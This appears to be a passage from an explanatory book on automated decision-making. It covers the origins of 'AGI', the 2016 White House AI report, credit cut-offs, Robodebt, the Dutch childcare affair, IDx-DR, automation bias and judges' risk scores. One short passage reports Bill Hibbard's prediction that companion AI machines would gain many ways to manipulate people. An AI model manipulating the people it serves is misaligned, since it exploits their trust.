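A ranking therefore amounts to an automated decision about which titles reach the screen, and the viewer chooses among them. A camper shopping for a stove experiences the ranking as a suggestion, but for the maker of a stove that never appears on the screen, it is close to final. The National Science and Technology Council took a similar view in 2016 when it listed "automated content curation systems" as an example of autonomy, alongside automated financial trading.

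The recommender is harder to check than the spam filter in one respect. A user can open the junk folder and see everything the filter removed, but Netflix gives users no list of the films its recommender left out. Missing a film usually matters little, though, and a viewer who knows the title can still search for it.

### The AI effect

People tend to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a computer can do it, a habit now known as the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck described it in *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI, first published in 1979. Whenever somebody got a computer to do something that had seemed to require intelligence, such as playing good draughts, critics replied that it wasn't really thinking. Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, said in 2002 that once researchers work out a piece of intelligence, people stop finding it magical and call it just a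 computation. The National Science and Technology Council also wrote that a problem may seem to need AI until someone solves it, after which people regard the solution as routine data processing.

Even the people building these products did not always call them AI. Graham began his article by asking how much of spam removal a programmer could automate "short of AI", then described a program that learned from examples. Linden and colleagues presented Amazon's recommender as targeted marketing.

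People had some reason not to call these systems AI. Graham's filter counts words and multiplies fractions, and it isn't obvious that doing this thousands of times amounts to intelligence. But if AI means doing work that people ordinarily do by thinking, sorting mail qualifies, however simple the arithmetic. The AI effect also leaves out a more ordinary reason people overlooked these systems. When a spam filter works, there is nothing to see, so people notice the junk that gets through instead.

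Surveys suggest that many people still don't notice the AI in everyday products. The Pew Research Center tested 11,004 American adults in December 2022 with six multiple-choice questions on the subject, and published the results in February 2023. Sixty-four per cent recognised AI in product recommendations based on earlier purchases, but only 51 per cent recognised it in an email service's spam detection. Thirty per cent answered all six questions correctly, and some of the right answers must have been guesses.

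In a survey published in January 2025, Gallup asked Americans about six kinds of product with AI features, including streaming services, online shops and weather apps. In the previous week, 99 per cent had used at least one of the six, but 64 per cent did not realise they had used any product with AI features. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers defined AI. Someone who checks the forecast and says she hasn't used AI may know that a computer produced it, but mean something else by the word.

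Both surveys took place after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made AI a household subject. Awareness in 2016 was probably lower, though neither survey measured it. Pew's result still casts some doubt on the idea that advisory AI came first and autonomous AI is new, because of the two products, people were less likely to recognise AI in the one that acts without asking them.

### The words "narrow AI" and "AGI"

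The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud defined the advanced form as AI systems "that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can reason with general knowledge. They could do almost any industrial or military job that otherwise needs a human mind, such as running a mine, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle. He added that such systems would not have to be conscious, so his definition avoided the question Searle had raised about minds.

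Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, worried mainly about armies that no longer needed people. He argued that people limit wars and arms races because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being "herded into senseless wars". If computers replaced them entirely, a government could have a military that obeyed at once and never objected. The term "artificial general intelligence" therefore began in an argument that combined two dangers people still confuse, that machines could do every job and that nobody would be left in a position to refuse an order.

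His phrase attracted little notice, and other researchers came up with it again a few years later. Goertzel wrote in a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Their working title was "Real AI". Goertzel asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

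Goertzel's memory of who suggested the term "AGI" varies. In the AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he was unsure whether it was Legg or Peter Voss, another AI developer, and recalled that both thought they had invented it. The term appealed partly because psychologists already used "general intelligence" for what IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel says the book came out in 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* dates the spread of the term to 2007. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only after the book was published.

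The working title, "Real AI", implied that spam filters and chess programs were not real AI. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Goertzel called the title too edgy because "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense". He had done narrow AI work himself, including applying machine learning to genetic data.

Goertzel believed he had taken the term "narrow AI" from the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil, who contrasted it with "strong AI". Goertzel disliked the pairing, partly because "narrow" and "strong" are not opposites and partly because philosophers already used "strong AI" for Searle's claim about minds. "Weak AI", the natural opposite of "strong AI", was no better, since it seemed insulting to call Deep Blue weak when it played chess so well. Replacing "strong" with "general" made both terms describe breadth.

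Goertzel still had reservations about the term because he thought that no real intelligence would ever be completely general, and that "artificial" wrongly suggested a tool. The vocabulary has a larger gap, since neither "narrow" nor "general" describes how much authority a system has.

In his 2007 talk, Goertzel said that work on narrow systems had contributed surprisingly little to general intelligence. He thought people in the 1960s had expected a program like Deep Blue to be a big step towards a machine that could really think. Goertzel's view was common among people who wanted to build AGI, and it gave them a reason to treat AGI as a separate field.

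### The White House report of 2016

By 2016 the distinction had reached American government policy. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published that October, the National Science and Technology Council described "remarkable progress" in narrow AI and said that it underpinned many commercial services, such as trip planning, shopping recommendations and ad targeting. The Council described general AI as a notional future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, and said that a "broad chasm" seemed to separate the two.

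The Council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. The officials who signed the covering letter wrote that machines with broad intelligence comparable to a person's were very unlikely in the next 20 years. A footnote gave a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries ahead. The Council also warned against extrapolating from success at a single task, and recalled Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would beat people at chess within 10 years, which ended up taking 40.

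The Council gave a technical reason for the gap: narrow AI was a set of separate problems that each appeared to need its own methods, so it was impractical to extend one solution into something general. That was a fair description of Graham's filter, which nobody could have extended to play chess. It holds up less well now, because general-purpose models do many of the tasks on the Council's list, including translation and image recognition. The 20-year forecast, however, runs until 2036, and people disagree about whether today's models count as general.

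The Council concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". It said the government should address existing security, privacy and safety risks and fund research on longer-term ones. Its main argument was that the right near- to medium-term policies would be "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified.

The forecast hardly matters if that argument is correct, since the government should do the same things either way. But some precautions may take decades to prepare or be worthwhile only if general AI is coming, in which case the conclusion depends heavily on the forecast. The Council did not list any such precautions and explain why they could wait. Its position was easier to defend for the next few years than for the next twenty.

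The Council wrote that using AI to make important decisions about people raised concerns about justice, fairness and accountability, and it discussed self-driving cars and drones at length. But it wanted officials to start from existing laws and adapt them where necessary. Most respondents to its public consultation agreed that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be a mistake at that stage.

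Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, mostly approved of the Council's report in *Review of “Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence”* (2017). He thought the Council was wise to set aside the "Singularity", the idea that machines will surpass human intelligence and take over. He agreed that narrow systems could be superhuman at one task and useless at everything else. His main complaint was that the Council called for a public debate but said nothing about helping the public understand this.

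Bundy pointed out that before AI, every intelligent thing people had met was general to some degree. A person who plays world-class Go can usually learn to drive, so people wrongly assume that a world-class Go program could at least drive a car. This makes a narrow system look more capable than it is. It can also distort fears about general AI, because each new success at a game seems to bring it closer.

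Bundy also found gaps in the Council's treatment of systems already in use. The Council recognised that a doctor who is professionally responsible for a diagnosis can't accept one from a machine without some explanation, but it didn't discuss how to solve this problem. It also didn't address the huge collections of personal data held by companies such as Google and Facebook, although ad targeting, one of its own examples of narrow AI, relies on them.

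In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin objected to the Council's comparison of the promise of AI with the effects of mobile computing. He thought the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain were better comparisons. He argued that because the mind has a physical basis, technology would eventually produce brains as good as ours and then better ones. He also predicted that people would adopt talking machines as constant companions, which would give the machines many ways to manipulate them.

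Hibbard's argument from physics supports the claim that such machines are possible, but not any claim about when they will arrive, so it does not refute a forecast of "at least decades". It does give a reason to prepare for them during those decades. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and means of every advanced AI system, while the Council had recommended transparency only for the decisions of state and local systems that received federal money.

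He expected two objections. The first was that publishing how AI works would help people build dangerous systems. He answered that governments should look for powerful AI as they already look for nuclear and biological weapons. The second was that openness would weaken companies and armies against their rivals. He replied only that the public's right to know should come first. He cited the Volkswagen emissions scandal to show that respectable firms can hide wrongdoing in secret software. Volkswagen's program, a very narrow piece of software, detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and changed how the engine ran without notifying the driver.

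## 2000s to 2023: narrow systems that settled people's cases

A mistake by a film recommender or a spam filter usually does little harm. Lenders and governments gave similar authority to equally narrow programs whose mistakes hurt people much more. One of the most harmful performed no calculation more complex than division.

### Credit scores and cut-offs

Fair Isaac, the American company now called FICO, began selling credit scorecards to lenders in the late 1950s. A scorecard gives an applicant points for facts in her record, such as years without a missed payment, and adds them up. Its designers set the points by comparing past borrowers who repaid with those who did not, so each total corresponds to an estimated chance of default. In 1989 the company introduced a score that any lender could use, calculated from credit bureaus' files.

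A score refuses nobody until the lender picks a cut-off, and the lender can work one out much as a spam filter's designer sets a threshold. Take the woman who asked her bank for £9,000 and had an estimated 14 per cent chance of defaulting. Suppose the bank earns £900 if she repays and loses £6,300 if she defaults. It breaks even when the chance of default is:

900 ÷ (900 + 6,300) = 12.5 per cent

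At a 14 per cent chance of default, the bank expects to lose £108 on her loan (0.86 × £900 − 0.14 × £6,300), so it refuses. If cheaper funding raised its profit on a repaid loan to £1,100, the break-even point would rise to 14.9 per cent and the bank would approve the loan, although nothing about her had changed.

Of every 100 applicants with her score, about 86 would have repaid. The bank cannot find out which ones it wrongly refused, because they never received a loan to repay. The designers of the next scorecard have repayment data mainly on people the bank approved, so they have to estimate whether the rest would have repaid.

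A cut-off can also change how carefully people look at a case. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American mortgages, advised lenders to be cautious about borrowers with FICO scores below 620. Benjamin Keys, Tanmoy Mukherjee, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig reported in 2010 that, among subprime loans with little paperwork, those just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below, the reverse of what the scores alone would predict. They concluded that lenders had checked borrowers above the line less carefully because those loans were easier to sell. Some economists dispute this explanation.

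### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, which Australians called Robodebt, to identify people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits and to demand the money back. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, investigated it and reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview, which describes how the system worked.

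The tax office knew what employers said they had paid each person over a year, or over whatever period the employer had named. Benefits, however, depended by law on what the person earned in each fortnight. The system handled the mismatch in four steps:

1. It compared the employer's figure with the income the person had declared to the benefits agency, Centrelink.
2. If they differed, it told the person to go online and explain.
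3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't disprove the employer's figure or simply agreed with it, the system spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period.
4. Wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit the person had received, the system recorded an overpayment and raised a debt.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian tax year, then loses her job and claims benefits until the end of June. She truthfully declares that she is earning nothing while on benefits. Her employer, however, tells the tax office that she was employed for the whole year. Dividing A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights gives an average income of A$1,000 a fortnight.

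| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit | None | Full |
| Conclusion | No overpayment | A$1,000 of undeclared income every fortnight |

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit's rules. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. On A$1,000 of income a fortnight, she would be entitled to only A$50, so the system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights. She actually owes nothing, but she is billed A$5,850, or A$6,435 if the government adds the 10 per cent penalty it could charge.

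The errors do not cancel out over the year, because averaging understates her income only from July to December, when she was not claiming benefits. If her employer had given the correct dates, the calculation would have assigned her A$2,000 a fortnight while she worked and nothing afterwards, and she would have had no debt. Averaging is accurate for people with steady jobs and correct dates, but people on benefits often have neither.

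### Taking the officer out

The department had matched tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers took about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, read them, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt started with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and left it to recipients to prove that they owed nothing.

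Its designers wanted people to have as little contact with staff as possible because the savings depended on it. They deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters. People had to account for earnings from as much as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their former employers had gone out of business. Some people never saw the letter because it went to an old address, and when they didn't reply, the system averaged their income.

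The department launched the online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the 2015 trials, in which only about 40 per cent of people had made contact. It was soon sending out 20,000 notices a week, as many as the number of files its officers used to review in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those in the online scheme, had debts based on averaging, a predictable result given the low contact rate in the trials.

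This looks a little like level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which a machine acts unless somebody vetoes it in time. But the veto belonged to the person being accused, who often didn't know it existed and might need a payslip to use it. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the Commission as saying that, on the government's side, there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase.

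### What the inquiry and the courts found

Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that reached the Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. Tribunal members later cancelled individual debts because an average could not prove what anyone had earned in a given fortnight. The department corrected those cases and kept using the method on everyone else. In 2018 an outside law firm sent a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, but officials neither finalised it nor acted on it. The government gave way only after two people sued in the Federal Court in 2019.

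According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some had been overpaid, so some of the debt was real, but the government had no legal basis for demanding it on an average alone. Bereaved relatives told the court of suicides that followed the demands.

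The government cancelled the debts, promised refunds and agreed to pay A$112 million more. The judge saw little evidence at that point that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a mistake more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then obtained many documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* says that two engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four did not engage in corrupt conduct.

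In June 2026, Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. In 2015, ministers had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

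The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, and that departments make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Publishing Robodebt's rules would have been unusually effective, because anyone who had done casual work could have spotted the flaw in them.

### Harm without capability

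Robodebt matched records, divided and subtracted. It used no machine learning and made no predictions, so calling it AI is a stretch. Murray and colleagues argue that its harms were "entirely predictable from the outset" because the method was so simple.

Robodebt shows that delegating decisions to even a simple system can do harm on a national scale if the system has authority over many people and the institution using it doesn't correct its errors. Greater capability might even have helped, since a program that could read a letter from a former employer or notice that someone had worked for only half the year would have raised fewer false debts. Capability still matters in general, because owners delegate more to systems that work well, and a very capable system can do things that a calculator can't.

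Automation is only part of the explanation. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. But in 2015 the department had also run a manual version, in which staff also relied on the employer's figure if a person didn't respond. An official who must apply a bad rule will produce the same false debts, only more slowly. The old officers prevented them because their job was to find out what people had really earned.

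### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

On the day of the judgment, Bill Shorten (2021), an Australian opposition politician, complained that no minister had lost their job over Robodebt, while the entire Dutch government had resigned over a similar scandal. Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch system kept officials in the process.

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors or fraud, and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for a manual check. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* says that the model treated lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of higher risk. It also says that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly, so they had to work out for themselves what was supposed to be wrong with it.

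The score was therefore a recommendation to investigate, and people made the decisions that ruined families. The tax authority applied the rules on an all-or-nothing basis. A family that had received €10,000 but could not prove it had paid the last €200 of its own contribution might have to repay all of it. The authority also often refused payment plans to parents it considered fraudsters. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

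Officials also stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents because they suspected a particular childcare agency, so the victims included parents the model had not flagged. This makes it hard to say how much of the damage the model caused, although it clearly helped to direct suspicion towards people without Dutch citizenship. Early official estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government later recognised well over 30,000 victims, many of whom had lost savings or homes.

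A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month. Rutte won the election already due two months later. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory handling of nationality data.

### An eye test that nobody reads

The company IDx took a more cautious route to automating a decision. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes had their eyes examined as often as doctors recommended. The company's system, IDx-DR, lets staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the retina and get an answer on the spot, without an eye specialist reading the image.

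The program first checks whether the photographs are good enough. Separate detectors then look for signs such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their results. The program then reports whether it has detected more than mild disease. If it has, the patient should see a specialist.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx's system at ten primary care sites. Abràmoff founded IDx, so the trial's safeguards against bias matter. The researchers froze the software and set the accuracy targets before the trial began. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Clinic staff photographed the patients' retinas after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images and a scan of the retina's layers, which an independent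 reading centre graded.

For 819 participants, the researchers had both a usable result from IDx-DR and a full expert grading:

| | IDx-DR detected disease | IDx-DR did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Mild or no disease | 65 | 556 | 621 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick people a test catches, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Abràmoff and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent, against targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent. The results were statistically adjusted, partly because the trial had deliberately recruited extra high-risk patients. The margin of error on sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true figure could be below the target. If IDx-DR had been wrong about all 40 people without a completed expert grading, sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent.

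The 65 people with a false alarm would see a specialist, who would find no serious disease, but nobody would look again at the 25 missed cases until the next screening. Those 25 included none of the 16 patients with the most advanced form of retinopathy. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly caught only 33 to 73 per cent of cases, though those studies did not compare the ophthalmologists directly with the system.

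The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in April 2018. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. The authorisation covered only people aged 22 or over with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes the system's job as picking out patients for referral, not giving a final diagnosis, and notes that the manufacturer takes on liability by contract.

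IDx-DR could miss problems outside its narrow task, just as MYCIN addressed the cholera but not the dehydration. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR gave six of them a negative result. It was not built to find glaucoma, but a specialist looking at the same eye might have noticed the sign. Patients who would otherwise have seen a specialist lose that chance of detection, but those who would have skipped the appointment lose nothing.

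Many patients skip exams they are referred for. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a later randomised trial, by Wolf and colleagues, in which every young person offered an autonomous AI exam completed it. Only 22 per cent of the comparison group, who got a referral and advice, completed an exam. But the paper also points out that when clinicians are taken out of the process, the system stops receiving expert corrections it could learn from.

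### Against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan made a general case against predictive optimization, which they define as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. The definition covers modern credit scoring but not Robodebt, which calculated past income without machine learning, or IDx-DR, which checks whether the patient already has a disease.

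They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight consequential systems to examine, including COMPAS, which estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. They argued that such systems fail on their own terms, because the same seven problems undermine the developers' claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. The loan applicant's 14 per cent risk does not reveal whether she would manage a smaller loan.
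- The available data may measure the wrong thing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that an American program for identifying patients who needed extra care predicted their medical costs instead of their illness. Less money had been spent on Black patients who were equally ill, so the program underrated their needs.
- The people whose records trained the model may differ from those it judges.
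- Some lives are hard to predict with any data. In a 2020 study by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, 160 teams used thousands of facts about families to predict how their children would fare, and the best did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.
- Adjusting the algorithm often can't remove differences in how well it works for different groups.
- Letting people contest decisions properly uses up much of the money that automation was supposed to save.
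- People who know what the model measures can change that without changing what matters.

Wang and colleagues concluded that developers should have to justify such a system, rather than critics having to prove harm. Coston and Kawakami (2022) make a less sweeping proposal in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. They propose questions for an institution to work through before it builds a predictive tool, including whether prediction is legitimate for the task.

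The usual reply is that people have many of the same faults. MYCIN's expert evaluators could not agree whether penicillin alone was acceptable, and employers have discriminated without any software. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to American employers, and reported in 2004 that those with typically white names got 50 per cent more callbacks than identical CVs with typically Black names. Psychologists have compared experts' judgement with statistical formulas since the 1950s, and the formulas have usually done as well or somewhat better. Mullainathan argued in 2019 that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. In the study of medical costs, his team could examine the program's results directly and find a better target for it to predict, but nobody can change the habits of thousands of recruiters in the same way.

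This is a good reply to anyone who would hand every decision back to officials, but it answers some of the seven problems better than others. A formula can beat an expert at predicting medical costs even when costs are the wrong thing to predict. A system's errors are easier to fix only if outsiders can find them and the system's owner wants to fix them. Australia's government kept Robodebt going for almost three years after newspapers had explained what was wrong. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* lists consistency as a benefit of such systems, but consistency also meant that Robodebt repeated the same mistake from case to case.

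The case for prediction is stronger in lending than in most of the other areas Wang and colleagues examined. Lenders have millions of past loans to learn from and find out within a few years whether each borrower repaid. In 2002, Freddie Mac's researchers, assessing their own employer's product, reported that its automated system predicted mortgage defaults better than human underwriters did and would have approved more applicants from groups that lenders had served badly. A bank that went back to relying on its officers' impressions would still have to explain how this helped the applicants those officers rejected.

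## What people add when they review a machine's recommendation

If a bank requires an officer to sign off on every decision its software recommends, the software formally only advises. How much the officer's review adds depends on how often he disagrees with the software and how often he is right when he does.

### When an override helps

Take cases with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an applicant will repay. Reversing a wrong recommendation gives a right answer, and reversing a right one gives a wrong answer. If reviewers override a share *o* of the recommendations, and a share *c* of those overrides correct an error, then:

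change in accuracy = o × c − o × (1 − c) = o(2c − 1)

Review raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. Suppose an officer overrides 100 of 1,000 recommendations, and 40 of those overrides correct an error. The other 60 introduce new errors, so accuracy falls by 2 percentage points. If he never overrides anything, accuracy stays the same and the software is in effect making the decisions.

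The more accurate the software is, the harder it is for an officer to improve on its recommendations. If it is wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000, an officer who overrides 100 can at best match its accuracy, because even if those 100 include all 50 errors, the other 50 were right. Reviewers can improve on a machine only if they override fewer than twice as many cases as it gets wrong.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose the officer approves 100 applicants whom the software refused because of a 14 per cent risk of default. About 86 of them repay, so 86 per cent of his overrides were right and accuracy has gone up. But at £900 earned on each repaid loan and £6,300 lost on each default, the bank is £10,800 worse off. If correcting an error is worth B and spoiling a right answer costs H, overrides pay only when:

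c > H ÷ (B + H)

For this bank the figure is 87.5 per cent, and the officer fell just short of it. The figure can be far below 50 per cent when missing an error is much worse than making a needless override.

### Students with an unreliable assistant

A reviewer who rarely disagrees may have checked each case and found nothing wrong, or may have stopped checking. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. It reported that people without the computer did better than those who had a very reliable but imperfect one. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) presented this finding as a warning about modern cockpits.

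Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment and gives the scores in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and a set of gauges. On 100 occasions they had to press a button, for example when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced these events. It failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong direction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

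| Events | Number | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent or wrong | 12 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid did better overall but much worse on the events where it failed. When it failed to flag an event, they missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students working without it. When it gave a wrong direction, they followed it 65 per cent of the time, although a gauge or map on the same screen contradicted it. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong directions.

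Someone who always followed the aid would have scored 88. The students corrected 5.6 of its 12 failures but erred in 5 of the 88 cases it got right, probably more through slips than deliberate disagreement, so their supervision added less than one point. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka then tested several remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference. Neither did telling students that they must verify every direction, or putting the word "Verify" on the screen beside each one. Only explaining automation bias to students helped. It cut the number of wrong directions they followed from 3.8 out of 6 to 2.6, but did not reduce the number of events they missed.

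The participants were students earning course credit, and professionals with something at stake may pay more attention. But Skitka reports that the problem persisted in a related simulation with two-person pilot crews. Institutions that rely on a second signature or a reminder to check, including companies whose programmers approve the actions of coding agents, have reason to test whether these safeguards work.

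### Judges with risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, and the judge can ignore the score. These courts have therefore produced some of the best evidence on what professionals add when they review a machine's recommendation.

Virginia introduced risk scores for nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. A score below a cut-off produced a recommendation for an alternative punishment. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below the cut-off with those just above it, who were otherwise much alike. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The recommendation clearly influenced judges, although fewer than half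 of the offenders recommended for an alternative received one.

Even so, the total amount of incarceration for nonviolent offences did not change, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This is partly because young people reoffend more often and so get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Using the scores made young defendants about 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the increase would have been 15 points.

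A judge who spares a 20-year-old with a high risk score has often made a bad override if the aim is to predict crime. But a judge who thinks young people are less to blame has a different aim, and measuring accuracy cannot show which aim is right. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) concluded that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people.

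A score can also influence a judge without changing the judge's view of the risk. Kentucky's bail judges already had risk scores when, in June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to demand money bail from defendants with low or moderate scores. This was like showing the loan officer "14 per cent: refuse" instead of just "14 per cent". Because the scores were calculated as before, Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could use the change to separate the effect of advice from the effect of information.

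Lenient decisions rose by about 50 per cent in low- and moderate-risk cases, partly because the new policy also required judges to consider the scores, which they had previously used in only about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for that, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases close to the high-risk line.

Her explanation is that a recommendation lets a judge share the blame if a released defendant commits a crime, because the judge can point out that the official advice was to release. Albright inferred this from the pattern of decisions and did not observe the judges' motives. But Virginia's judges had told Stevenson and Doleac something similar, that releasing a person who reoffends is worse for a judge than detaining someone who would not have reoffended. If Albright is right, a recommendation may change what a judge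 does without changing what the judge believes.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Unlike Virginia and Kentucky, Dane County in Wisconsin chose at random which cases judges would see scores for. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial. Clerks calculated the Public Safety Assessment, a set of scores based on criminal history and age, for each arrested person. If the case number ended in an even digit, they gave the judge a printout of the scores and a recommendation of either cash bail, which requires a deposit, or a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return to court. If the number was odd, the judge got no printout.

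The preliminary data cover 1,891 cases from the first year:

| | No printout | Printout |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds | 705 | 705 |
| Signature bond, and the person later missed court | 218 | 221 |
| Signature bond, and the person did not miss court | 487 | 484 |

The printout made almost no difference to how many people got a signature bond. Working out whether it improved decisions is harder, because the court cannot observe how someone given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. The bank had the same difficulty with the applicants it refused.

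The judge can make a mistake by giving a signature bond to someone who misses court, or by demanding cash from someone who would have turned up anyway. The table shows the first mistake directly. The second can't be observed, but randomisation largely solves this problem. The last digit of the case number determined the groups and has nothing to do with reliability, so both groups should contain about the same share of people who would have turned up. If fewer of those people got signature bonds in one group, more of them must have faced a demand for cash. Counting both kinds of mistake, the judge's error rate was less than one percentage point higher with the printout, which is well within the range of chance.

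Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, applied a more refined version of this reasoning to the same interim data. They found no significant improvement on missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The judge would have disagreed with the recommendation in 30 per cent of cases without seeing it, and still disagreed in about 25 per cent after seeing it.

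They also estimated what would have happened if the recommendation had decided every case. The trial had no such group, so they could only calculate the range in which the result must lie. Even at the end of that range most favorable to the recommendation, it would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge on missed court dates and violent crime, mainly by demanding cash from people who would have caused no trouble. The override formula implies that more than half of the judge's disagreements with the recommendation on those two outcomes were right. A large language model in the judge's place also did worse than the judge.

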